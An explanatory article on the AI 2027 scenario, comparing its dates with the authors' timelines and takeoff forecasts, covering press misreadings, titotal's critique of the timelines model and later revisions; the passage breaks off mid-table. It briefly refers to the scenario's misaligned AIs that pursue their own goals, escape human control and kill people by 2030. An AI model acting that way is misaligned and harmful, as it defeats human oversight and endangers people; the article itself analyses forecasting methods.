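The forecasts still had some influence. The takeoff forecast helped the team decide how to space the milestones after the superhuman coder. When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, the team considered setting the story about a year later. Kokotajlo has said they decided against it because it would take time and the implications would hardly change. He also said they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the timelines model that 2027 was implausible.

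The timelines forecast was therefore a check on the date rather than its source. The check was easy to pass because Lifland's 80% range from the benchmarks-and-gaps method ran from December 2025 to after 2050. A range that wide makes a superhuman coder plausible in 2027, 2032 or almost any other year of the following decade.

### The story's dates and the forecast's

The takeoff forecast's dates compare with the race ending as follows:

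| Milestone | Scenario | Forecast median | Forecast 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | none |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | August 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | December 2027 | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

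In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the dates differ because they kept adjusting their forecasts after "locked in the progression in the scenario" had already been done. They add that their uncertainty is large enough to make the scenario's dates "nearly as plausible as our medians". This is fair for the last three milestones, since a difference of four months means little when the range extends past 2100. FutureSearch's forecasters weren't far off for the SAR either, with a median of October 2027. But the footnote applies only to what happens after March 2027. The scenario's date for the superhuman coder, about three years earlier than Lifland's final median, needs a separate justification.

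The footnote also helps explain why AI 2027's list of supplements puts superintelligence in 2028 rather than December 2027. The 2028 date probably comes from the forecast, whose median is April 2028.

The four-month difference for superintelligence matches the difference between the sum of the stage medians and the median for the whole takeoff. The simulated medians for the three stages add up to about nine months, the time from March to December 2027 in the story, while the median for the whole takeoff is thirteen months. This is only an arithmetic match, and the authors don't give it as their method. The individual stages match less closely than the total, lasting five, three and one months in the story, compared with medians of 3.6, 3.6 and 1.9 months.

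Three medians can add up to less than the median of the total. Suppose each of three stages is equally likely to take 2, 3 or 10 months, independently of the others. The median for each stage is 3 months, so the three medians add up to 9. But the whole process takes 9 months or less only if no stage takes 10 months, and the chance of that is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 30%. The median for the total is 15 months, because at least one stage will probably take 10 months, even though each has only a one-in-three chance of doing so.

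A story in which every stage takes its typical time will therefore finish earlier than the forecast's median. To avoid this, a writer has to choose a stage to delay.

During 2027, the scenario's AIs go from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. AI 2027 calls this pace "roughly our median guess" and says progress could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower, which would mean anything from ten weeks to five years. The supplement's forecast has a much longer tail on the slow side, with about a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100 even if the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

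### Why the peak comes before the median

In AI 2027, the takeoff's speed is near the authors' median forecast, but the takeoff starts earlier than their median date. They defend the starting date as their mode, or most likely date, which comes before the median because their forecast has a long tail of late dates.

Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps method gave a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, 44 months after the scenario came out. Assume, for illustration, that the waiting time follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve on which taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. Its width depends on a number called σ (sigma). With σ = 0.7, about two-thirds of the probability lies between half the median and twice the median, so between early 2027 and the summer of 2032. The peak of a lognormal distribution is at:

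mode = median × e^(−σ²)

Here e^(−0.49) is about 0.61, and 0.61 × 44 gives 27 months. The most likely moment is around July 2027, about a year and a half before the median. The probabilities for each year are as follows:

| Year | Chance that the superhuman coder arrives | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (from April) | 1% | 1% |
| 2026 | 13% | 15% |
| 2027 | 20% | 34% |
| 2028 | 17% | 51% |
| 2029 | 13% | 64% |
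| 2030 | 10% | 74% |
| 2031 | 7% | 81% |
| Later | 19% | 100% |

(The totals use unrounded figures.)

Half of the probability falls in the 44 months before the median, while the other half can spread over decades after it. The curve is therefore higher before the median, even though arrival is equally likely before and after it.

In this example, 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance that the coder arrives by March 2027, as it does in the story, is only about 18%. Someone who accepted these numbers would be about 82% confident that the scenario is too fast.

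The date of the peak depends on the width of the curve. With σ = 0.5 the peak moves to early 2028, and with σ = 1 it moves back to the summer of 2026. If the median stays the same, greater uncertainty makes the most likely date earlier. That makes the most likely date an odd basis for choosing when to set a story, because a forecaster who became less certain would have to describe faster progress. Lifland's simulated range was wider than the one in this example and wouldn't have exactly this shape, so the example shows only how one forecast can have a mode of 2027 and a median of late 2028.

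### Whose most likely year it was

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge in *Footnotes*, the notes to the scenario, that the authors disagreed about the dates, so their phrase "something like our mode" needs explanation. Lifland was similarly cautious on AXRP, recalling that basically everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to the modal year.

The medians fell later than the story's dates, by an amount that varied by author. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, about a year later than in the story. Lifland's was 2031. His median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the estimate from either of his models, because he allowed for the chance that the models were flawed or had left something out, and because other ways of thinking about the question pointed to later dates.

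A forecast with a median of 2030 can have a mode of 2027. If Lifland's final forecast was lognormal with a median in mid-2030, its mode would be in mid-2028 with a σ of 0.7, or in the summer of 2027 with a σ of about 0.9. His 80% range, which ended after 2050, was wider than even a σ of 0.9 implies. So 2027 could have been close to his most likely year, but only because he was so unsure about the date.

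Dean, a co-author of AI 2027, described a different path in *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), posted as romeo. In this scenario, which he called his "mainline", takeoff happens in 2032. He wrote it over three Sundays, seven months after AI 2027 came out, and warned that it wasn't very well researched, but he considered it a very central story of how he expected AI to develop.

### A likely year and a likely path

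Choosing the most likely path through several years is much harder than the well-defined task of choosing the most likely year for one event, because the answer depends on how much detail the path includes.

Suppose a story has ten independent turning points, each with two possible outcomes, and the writer always picks the one with a 70% chance. The resulting path has a probability of 0.7^10, or just under 3%. It is the most likely of the 1,024 possible paths, since changing the outcome at even one turning point lowers the probability to about 1.2%, but it still has about a 97% chance of being wrong somewhere. Adding an eleventh turning point would lower the story's probability further without making it less useful to a reader.

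A rough estimate for AI 2027 gives even lower numbers. The illustrative curve above gives an 18% chance that the superhuman coder arrives by March 2027. If it does, the takeoff forecast puts the chance of superintelligence by December at a little under half, so the chance that both arrive on schedule is around 8%. The story also specifies what the misaligned AIs want, and Lifland thought the team had given those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Including them lowers the chance to about 1%, before counting the stolen model, the whistleblower or the oversight committee's vote.

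The estimate would be lower still if the coder's date and the speed of takeoff were unrelated, but Lifland told AXRP that he considers them closely correlated. If AI companies can automate coding within a couple of years, it must have taken less computing power and fewer new ideas than many people feared, and the same is then probably true of the next steps. A scenario with an early superhuman coder should therefore also have a fast takeoff. Likewise, a later coder suggests a slower takeoff. The supplement's one-year takeoff is a forecast for a world in which AI automates coding by March 2027, so a reader who expects that milestone in 2032 can't get the date of superintelligence just by adding a year.

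Lifland himself raised another difficulty with always choosing the most likely next event. If each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event, the most likely outcome in any given month is that none happens, so a writer who goes month by month will never include one. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, however, the chance of at least one is 63%. A path with no such events is therefore unusually quiet, though it is still the most likely one, because each path with a single event in a specified month has a probability of only about 1%.

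The team tried to correct for this by including some surprising events, and Lifland thought in hindsight that they should probably have included more. He acknowledged that any specific surprise is very unlikely and gives critics something to attack. He also admitted that they had never worked out exactly what they were trying to maximise. He said they tried to choose the most likely outcome on the big questions, such as when AI would take over research, whether it would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved, and then filled in details they knew were individually improbable. For instance, Kokotajlo and Lifland specify the type of contract through which the Defense Department pays OpenBrain, but say in a note that they aren't at all confident it is the most likely arrangement and chose it to be concrete.

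Even in this looser sense, only the race ending follows the most likely path. For the slowdown ending, the authors started from the same bad position and asked how humans would most plausibly stay in control, assuming they did. They found this ending harder to write than the race ending. For a while they tried to write a version in which humanity succeeded even though a pause of two or three months wasn't enough to make AI safe, but they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic.

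### The case for the modal path

That failed attempt is one of the better arguments for writing detailed scenarios. A general statement such as "governments might slow down to solve alignment" sounds plausible until someone has to decide which government acts, how long it waits and what its rivals do in the meantime. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals also run into difficulties when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the outcome. AI 2027 compares writing scenarios to the American military's exercises for a war over Taiwan. People can learn from such an exercise without believing that the war will start in the year of the exercise.

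A story set in 2030 would have the same benefits, so they don't explain why AI 2027 uses the mode instead of the median. A better reason is that if there is a one-in-five chance that AI automates coding in 2027, governments and companies have to be ready for it, and that case leaves them the least time. The AI Futures Project makes this point when it restates its position that AGI might come soon, that nobody can confidently name the year, and that people should prepare for an early arrival.

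An early date also keeps the story closer to known trends. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and its authors consider those two years much better grounded than what follows. Moving the superhuman coder to 2030 would have required three more years of invented politics and technology before the events the authors most wanted to examine, giving readers far more reason to doubt the setting.

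But this is only a weak reason to prefer 2027 to 2028, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. In the example, the two years have probabilities of 20% and 17%. A story set in 2028 would have been almost as likely, still alarmingly soon, and in line with Kokotajlo's median. The authors had chosen 2027 when it was their lead author's median. After his median changed, they kept the date because the manuscript already used it and it was still close to the mode.

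### How readers took the title

The main drawback of following the most likely path is that the story will probably look wrong. Most of the probability lies after March 2027, so readers who check the scenario against the news will usually find the real world running late. They may conclude that the forecast has failed, although its authors expected a delay. The choice also makes the authors harder to hold to account, because they can point to their medians if events come late and to their story if events come early. A fair test has to compare events with the published probabilities rather than the plot.

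*AI 2027* has a year in its title, so readers could easily take it as a prediction for that year, and the website's wording encouraged that reading. Its opening describes the scenario as the authors' "best guess" and says that their goal is predictive accuracy, while the statement that their medians were later was in a footnote to that sentence. The site's summaries of the supplements are blunter, with phrases such as "AI 2027 predicts AIs with superhuman coding ability in 2027". The medians were in the timelines supplement, and Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2028 was already public in April 2025, but it is a lot to expect readers to look for this information after finishing the scenario.

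*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an early review on LessWrong, remarked that nobody associated with the project, except perhaps Jurkovic, seemed to expect things to go as fast as they do in the story. Someone who appears to be Jurkovic replied that he didn't either, and gave the second half of 2028 as his median for AGI.

The authors made the point more prominent in stages. They first added a note, dated 22 November 2025, to the introduction to AI 2027, explaining that 2027 was their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In December they added a remark to the March 2027 chapter that Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had been 2030. They also corrected that chapter's graph of AI time horizons. They replaced the original curve, which contained a mistake, with an actual trajectory from the timelines model and added two more trajectories that reach the superhuman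 coder at Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians. They added a disclaimer to both the timelines and takeoff supplements that these rely substantially on intuitive judgment.

At the end of December the team published a new model with later dates, which caused more confusion. Several newspapers reported that the team had pushed back its date for the apocalypse, and Inc ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". But Kokotajlo had never been confident of 2027, and even in the scenario the AIs don't kill people until 2030.

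The AI Futures Project listed three kinds of error in this coverage. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the earlier forecast's most likely year with the new model's result for typical inputs, which is closer to a median. The same four outlets attributed the default date on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, but it came from Lifland's inputs.

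A reader can make the second error even when every individual number is right. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Measuring from the story's 2027 adds a year to that change, and measuring to a date based on Lifland's later estimates makes it look larger still. A forecaster who published the mode one year and the median the next could appear to have pushed the date back without changing any beliefs.

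The authors accepted some blame for this. They called the comparison wrong but "tricky", since they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. In the comments on a second copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, one of them said they had written to the contact address of each publication. One publication replied and denied that anything was wrong with its article.

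## Criticism of the timelines model and the authors' replies

Lifland estimates that the timelines forecast took about 5% as much effort as the scenario, yet it has attracted much of the serious criticism. He says almost none of the people who read late drafts of the scenario looked at the forecast. FutureSearch's forecasters did, but the team mainly wanted their numbers and didn't ask them to review how the models worked. In June 2025, after almost a million people had visited the website, titotal published his long critique of the model's arguments and code.

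Lifland replied in a comment for himself and Kokotajlo, and the team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. AI Futures Project published a much longer reply in December 2025. By then, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, had gone through the dispute point by point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Some of the objections could move the forecast date of the superhuman coder by years, while others don't affect it.

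### Infinity in 45 months

Because each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, the superexponential curve reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time, or 45 months. titotal pointed out that this limit doesn't depend on the AI's starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user had tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a horizon 60 billion times shorter. The most likely date was still 2026, and the median was only 2035.

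Mowshowitz agreed that a model shouldn't behave like this. He suggested that the doublings should start to shrink only once the horizon reaches several minutes, but he thought the flaw didn't matter for a forecast that always starts at 15 minutes. He didn't object to the infinity, since he considers nonsense an acceptable output for a model that has reached a singularity.

AI Futures Project replied that the experiment shortened the AI's starting horizon but should also have lengthened its doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, an AI with a much shorter horizon should take much longer to double it. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. Each earlier doubling would take longer than the next, so the first would last about 16 years and the AI would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes, which removes the absurd result.

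This answers the experiment well but leaves the forecast for 2025 unchanged. The ceiling of 45 months still depends on only two numbers, the doubling time and the 10% by which each doubling time shrinks, and the forecasters gave a range only for the first. titotal found it "crazy" that the 10% had no range. Reaching Lifland's threshold of 10 work-years, before any speed-ups from AI, takes 51 months if each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, 37 months if it takes 10% less, and 28 months if it takes 15% less. Lifland added a range for this percentage in his May 2025 revision.

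titotal also wanted a range for the starting horizon, since METR's own estimate has wide error bars. The authors thought this was plausible but wouldn't change much. They are right about the superexponential case, where starting at 5 minutes instead of 15 adds just over a month to Lifland's path. In the exponential case it adds seven months.

### Whether doublings really get easier

The original forecast gave four arguments for superexponential growth, and titotal thought none of them justified putting 40–45% on this particular curve.

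One of Lifland and Jurkovic's arguments was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them, and that adjusting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. But titotal showed that the adjustment makes recent progress look slower. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training ended, and Grok 3 one month after. Their releases were 23 months apart, so the end of training was 29 months apart, and the same improvement took six months longer than the release dates suggest. Mowshowitz agreed with titotal on this, and Lifland withdrew the argument.

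Another argument for a superexponential curve was the recent acceleration in METR's data. titotal replied that the trend might have moved to a faster but steady rate, or that companies had made a one-time gain by training models to work as agents, a possibility METR had also raised. Mowshowitz thought a one-time gain was unlikely to be nearly over, because companies still had many obvious ways to improve agents. But the authors conceded in December that the acceleration was not strong evidence for a superexponential curve. They now rely on the other two arguments, which are conceptual.

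The first of these is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. The 10% rule implies that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes about 60% as much progress as going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this even for people. He argued that an amateur can get through a week's programming by following tutorials, but a year-long project takes someone with years of experience. He expected the difference to be greater for language models because they learn from examples, and far more examples exist of short tasks than of long ones.

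Lifland replied that anyone doing a long task repeats the same few steps: divide the work, try a part, notice mistakes and revise the plan. An AI that gets better at these steps gets better at every long task, whereas short tasks depend more on separate pieces of knowledge. Mowshowitz similarly argued that someone who can keep a project going for a year has solved most of the problems of keeping it going for ten years. On this view, longer tasks are harder mainly because errors accumulate, so an AI that can recover from its errors has overcome the main obstacle.

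Lifland also tested the 10% figure against his own intuition. He estimated how much harder some jumps in task length were than others, without looking at what his answers meant for the model. His estimates implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. By this standard, the published curve bends slightly too much at the start and far too little later. He called this weak evidence, and it is only one person's impression of his own coding, but he had little else to go on.

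### The argument from infinite horizons

The last argument is that a sufficiently capable AI must eventually have an infinite time horizon. METR's researchers made this argument when they introduced the measure. They reasoned that if an AI can do everything human experts can at the required success rate, no task is too long for it, so the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned the argument in April 2025 without fully endorsing it. titotal pointed out that they were relying on a curve that reaches infinity while doubting the only argument that it should.

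By December the authors had accepted the argument. They think much of the disagreement is about definitions. METR defines a task's length by how long a person takes to do it, so an infinite horizon only requires the AI to match people at tasks of every length. An infinite horizon sounds absurd if length means inherent difficulty, since some problems will be too hard for any AI. The authors add that the AI must work at least as fast as a person and use no more than its share of computing power.

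Even a superhuman AI might fail more often on longer tasks. The authors think its success rate would probably either rise with task length, because the AI gets more time and computing power for longer tasks, or fall but level off above 80%. In either case, its 80% horizon would be infinite. They think it less likely that the rate would drop below 80% on extremely long tasks.

Lifland illustrated this with a human programmer sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary person needs for one. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the programmer can recognise a correct result, the chance of at least one success is:

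1 − (1 − p)^100

This reaches 80% when p is only 1.6%. The example works only if successes can be recognised, which is easy when a program must pass a test and much harder when a research project has no clear standard.

The argument makes it likely that growth becomes superexponential eventually, but it doesn't show that this starts at a time horizon of 15 minutes. The authors acknowledge that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though they expect a visible departure earlier. Lifland guesses that the departure becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. The starting point is crucial for a forecast of 2027, because going from 15 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 33 months if growth is exponential and 24 months if it is superexponential from the start.

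titotal had a further objection, about how fast the curve becomes. With the published inputs, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, and he asked what could cause such an improvement. Computing power, data and staff barely change in five weeks, and the model counts AI's contribution to research separately. Most simulations stop long before 1,000 work-years, but on Lifland's path the last doubling, from five work-years to ten, still takes only about four weeks. Better planning skills could explain that if they arrive suddenly and apply to everything, which nobody has yet measured.

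The authors now say they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%. In the June exchange, Lifland wrote that someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of his updated model would still get a more than 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

### Many curves fit the same data

titotal fitted two different curves to METR's 11 data points. One was the superexponential formula, which fitted best with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each doubling 8.4% shorter than the last. The other was a curve of his own that also speeds up but never becomes infinite. Both had three adjustable numbers and fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

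He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would reach the two forecasters' thresholds:

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 work-months) | Reaches Lifland's threshold (10 work-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The model's superexponential curve with AI speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
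| Exponential at the 2024–25 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| titotal's alternative curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these and didn't consider them equally likely. AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on its own blog. The two sides disagree about what to do next. titotal thought a model with nine or more parameters was far too complicated for 11 data points. The authors replied that if they left out something important, such as AI speeding up research, they would have to adjust the result by intuition anyway, and that putting it in the model lets readers see the adjustment.

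Mowshowitz pointed out that the forecasters hadn't chosen most of the parameters to fit METR's data, so the usual warning about overfitting only partly applies. That also means the data provide little support for those parameters. Every date in the table is consistent with METR's measurements, so a reader needs some other reason to prefer the early ones.

### The interpolation bug

A model of AI progress should also give sensible results when run backwards from March 2025, since nothing special happened to AI then. titotal ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI research had sped up by about two-thirds since 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithms improve only 3–30% faster. The model's higher figure came from how the code calculated the progress multiplier between its starting value and its value when the superhuman coder arrives.

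In Lifland's version the multiplier starts at about 1.1 and ends at 8.5. If x is the fraction of the progress completed, the published code calculated:

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^x

Lifland had meant to apply exponential growth only to AI's extra contribution, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add back the 1 that represents human research:

multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^x

He reasoned that going from a 10% speed-up to 20% is about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The two formulas agree only at the endpoints.

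| Progress towards the superhuman coder | Published code | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| −25% (the past) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The value of 0.66 is impossible by definition, because it would mean that AI tools once made research slower than having no AI at all. titotal calculated that if the published formula were made to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, its final multiplier would be only 1.17. The intended formula gives values near 1 for past years and can still reach 8.5. A reader commenting on the critique suggested nearly the same fix.

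The bug made the modelled speed-ups from AI too large too early. With Lifland's central inputs, the published code shortens the wait for a superhuman coder to 52% of what it would be without speed-ups, while the correct formula shortens it only to 65%. His exponential path therefore takes about 50 months instead of 40, and his superexponential path about 27 instead of 21. AI Futures Project found that, in the full simulation, the correction makes his median for the time-horizon method nine months later.

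It also largely answers titotal's complaint that the curves fit past data poorly. METR gives GPT-3, a model from mid-2020, an 80% time horizon of about two seconds. Running Lifland's central inputs backwards from 15 minutes in March 2025 gives these dates for that horizon:

| Growth | Published code | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | About 2016 | Mid-2019 |
| Exponential | Early 2021 | Late 2021 |

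The correction moves the superexponential curve from four years too early to one year too early, but makes the exponential curve somewhat worse. The authors admit the improvement was mostly luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it. They also put little weight on the oldest points, because METR used a different kind of task for those models and a two-second horizon for GPT-3 seems too high to them.

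To check the multiplier, the authors collected estimates from six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, of how much earlier AI models had sped up research. The corrected curve roughly agrees with these estimates. The timelines model now matches its authors' beliefs about the past, but nobody has measured the true speed-ups, so this check tests consistency more than accuracy.

### RE-Bench and the trend that restarts

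The authors had answered criticism of the time-horizon method by saying they preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps method, which depends less on the shape of the curve. titotal thought this method was worse in many ways, beginning with its use of RE-Bench.

He had two complaints about the S-shaped curve that Lifland and Jurkovic fitted to the benchmark scores. First, they assumed a ceiling of 2.0, but when he let a program choose the ceiling, the result was close to the scores AI had already reached. Second, they reported that other ceilings made little difference, but they had tried only 1.75 to 2.25, all above the score of 1.5 that they were forecasting. If the ceiling were 1.4, AI would never reach that score.

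Lifland replied that a ceiling near 0.5 makes no sense when METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. This is convincing, and Mowshowitz saw no practical difference between the remaining ceilings. titotal also complained that the simulation didn't use the fitted curve, only dates the forecasters had chosen. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by judgment, but agreed that the write-up should have been clearer about it.

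The chosen dates caused a bigger problem. The method assumes that when AI saturates RE-Bench, its 80% time horizon is about 2.5 hours and is doubling every three months. Getting from 15 minutes to 2.5 hours takes 3.3 doublings. Lifland's median allows about 22 months for this, or one doubling every 6.6 months, after which the pace more than doubles. titotal said it was as if AI progress froze for two years and then resumed, a comparison Mowshowitz couldn't follow. The pace does jump, though "froze" exaggerates the change. Jurkovic's median allows about a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, which is much closer to the assumed three-month pace.

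The shortcut also applies the three-month doubling time in the exponential case, where the doubling time should by definition have stayed at 4.5 months, so exponential growth is faster than it should be. Lifland liked titotal's analysis of these inconsistencies and agreed that the method might be better without RE-Bench, which he said was partly left over from a version of the model from before METR published its time horizons.

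titotal found one more inconsistency, which works in the opposite direction. The estimate for engineering complexity also assumes a three-month doubling time, but in the superexponential case five more doublings have taken place by then, and each would last less than two months. Using the shorter time would bring the superhuman coder forward by a little over a month.

Mowshowitz was more worried than titotal about the thresholds. In the time-horizon method, Lifland and Jurkovic disagree about the required horizon by a factor of more than 80. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, they agree exactly on the first milestone after RE-Bench. That milestone is well short of a superhuman coder, so their disagreement could lie in the later gaps. But their totals for those gaps, 24.5 and 16.6 months, differ by about eight months, while the difference in required horizons corresponds to 28 months under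 exponential growth. Their estimates in the two methods don't seem to reflect the same beliefs about how hard the job is.

### Gaps nobody has listed

Most of the gaps are direct guesses about technology that doesn't exist yet, and titotal saw no way to check them. Mowshowitz agreed, and would have used the gaps to inform a general estimate but left them out of the final calculation.

A list of gaps can also include only difficulties that people already know about. AI systems have often done well on a test and then turned out to lack something the test didn't require, and crossing the six known gaps may reveal new ones in the same way. Lifland remarked that progress on easily checked tasks had affected real work less than he expected, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

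The model allows for unknown gaps in a row labelled "Other", which adds 15% to the known gaps in Lifland's forecast, 10% in Jurkovic's and 25% in FutureSearch's. If the unknown gaps were as large as the known ones, Lifland's total would rise from 42.5 months to 74, almost exactly FutureSearch's total. AI would shorten the extra months by speeding up research, but the delay would still be well over a year.

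The objection can't show how large the missing gaps are, and it would apply to any forecast made this way. Some gaps may also be smaller than expected, because an AI that learns to manage long projects could acquire several of the later skills in the process. But 10–15% is a small allowance for a job that no AI had come close to doing.

### If 2028 passes without a superhuman coder

The forecasters assumed that hiring and growth in computing power would slow from about 2028. These slowdowns matter mainly for the slower paths, and they matter less the more AI has sped up research. Halving the contribution of computing power would reduce overall progress by a quarter if AI gave no help, but by only an eighth if AI had made algorithms improve three times as fast.

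titotal's last curve represents a more pessimistic view, in which companies use up the gains from recent methods within a year or two and then get stuck. He chose the ten-hour limit arbitrarily, but he noted that many technologies follow S-curves and that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. The model has no equivalent. Even in its subexponential case, the horizon never stops growing. Long delays can still come from the extremes of the other ranges, such as a very slow first doubling.

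If progress depends mainly on adding computing power, failing to reach the goal by 2028 should make a forecaster expect a long wait, because growth in chips would be slower by then. That slowdown matters less if AI is already doing much of the research. Forecasters can't tell which case applies from the METR data that titotal and the authors argued over in 2025, because the data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly and AI was contributing little.

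### The circulated graph

The graph in the scenario's March 2027 chapter showed past time horizons and a curve rising towards the superhuman coder. Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it when new models came out, and Alexander described one result as support for the team's prediction. titotal found that the curve didn't come from the timelines model. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The original version also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve badly.

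Lifland agreed that the curve didn't represent typical runs of the model. He had drawn a simplified version to match the scenario and had run out of time to replace it. The authors later discovered that the curve also differed from the one they had intended, because their code made each doubling of the logarithm of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so the steps went 4, 16, 256 instead of 4, 8, 16.

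They argue that the mistake made their case look weaker than it was. The curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, so new AI systems that landed on the curve were ahead of the timelines model's own path. This is correct, but as they also acknowledge, those results were mostly evidence that horizons were doubling quickly, and gave little evidence about whether the doubling time was getting shorter. The graph had no effect on the forecast's dates, but it made the forecast look more closely tied to data than it was.

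### What the corrections add up to

Lifland first wrote in a June comment that the critique wouldn't significantly move the team's overall median, but he later edited the comment to say that a significant change was plausible. After the authors addressed all the problems raised by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small improvements of their own, Lifland's median for the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. Nine of those 27 months came from fixing the interpolation bug. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

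Mowshowitz concluded that the critique changed the forecast's dates but not its main ideas. He still found 2027 plausible for a superhuman coder, though his own median was substantially later. He wanted a simpler model with more uncertainty about when and how much growth speeds up, and he thought titotal held AI forecasting to the standards of physics. *The practical value of flawed models*, a LessWrong reply, likewise praised titotal's technical work but found his philosophical conclusions too confident.

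Mowshowitz's verdict is fair to the model's general mechanism, in which better AI speeds up AI research. But it is too generous to the published dates, because a 27-month shift is longer than the time between the scenario's publication and the arrival of the superhuman coder in it.

| Fault | Did the authors admit it? | Effect on the date of the superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier rises too early (interpolation bug) | Yes | Median nine months later |
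| Infinite horizon after 45 months from any starting point | No; they say the doubling time must change with the starting point | None for a start at 15 minutes |
| No range for the 10% reduction | Lifland added one in May 2025 | 14 months later at 5%, nine months earlier at 15% (Lifland's threshold, before speed-ups) |
| No range for the starting horizon | They found a range plausible but unimportant | Starting at 5 minutes adds one to seven months before speed-ups |
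| Too much weight on superexponential growth | No; they now favour more weight | Lifland's path moves from late 2026 to mid-2028 if growth is exponential (published code) |
| Argument from unreleased models | Yes; Lifland withdrew it | Not known |
| Poor fit to past data | Yes; they blame mainly the interpolation bug | Included in the nine months |
| RE-Bench dates conflict with the time-horizon trend | Yes; Lifland said RE-Bench might not belong in the model | Not known |
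| Small allowance for unknown gaps | They had included an allowance | Over a year later if unknown gaps equal the known ones (Lifland's inputs) |
| Graph didn't show a typical run | Yes | None |
| All corrections to the time-horizon method together | Yes | Lifland's median moves from August 2027 to November 2029 |

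## How the forecasts moved after publication

Corrections added 27 months to Lifland's time-horizon median. Eighteen of those months came in May 2025, a month after the scenario came out and before titotal's critique, and fixing the interpolation bug added the other nine. At the end of 2025 the authors replaced the whole model, which moved their dates later again, and in 2026 they moved the dates earlier three times. By November 2026 they were again forecasting that AI would take over AI research in 2027, but based on evidence that didn't exist when they wrote the scenario.

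### May 2025: research gets harder

Lifland described the first revision in an appendix to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast. Peter Johnson had suggested or inspired all the changes, though Lifland noted that neither Johnson nor the forecast's other contributors necessarily endorsed them. The results for the superhuman coder (SC) are as follows, with 80% intervals in brackets:

| Method | April 2025 median | May 2025 median | Modal year |
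|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) | 2026, then 2027 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) | 2027, then 2027 and 2028 about equal |

The biggest correction concerned diminishing returns. The April version assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast. The May version assumed instead that each doubling of the total research done brings the same amount of progress.

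Suppose the total amount of research doubles every two years, and AI then permanently doubles the rate of new research. Over the next four years, the April version would give four doublings of progress instead of two. In the May version, the total would grow sevenfold, or about 2.8 doublings, instead of fourfold. The company would end up about one doubling ahead and then improve at the old pace, unless AI sped up research even more.

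| Change | Time-horizon median | Benchmarks-and-gaps median |
|---|---|---|
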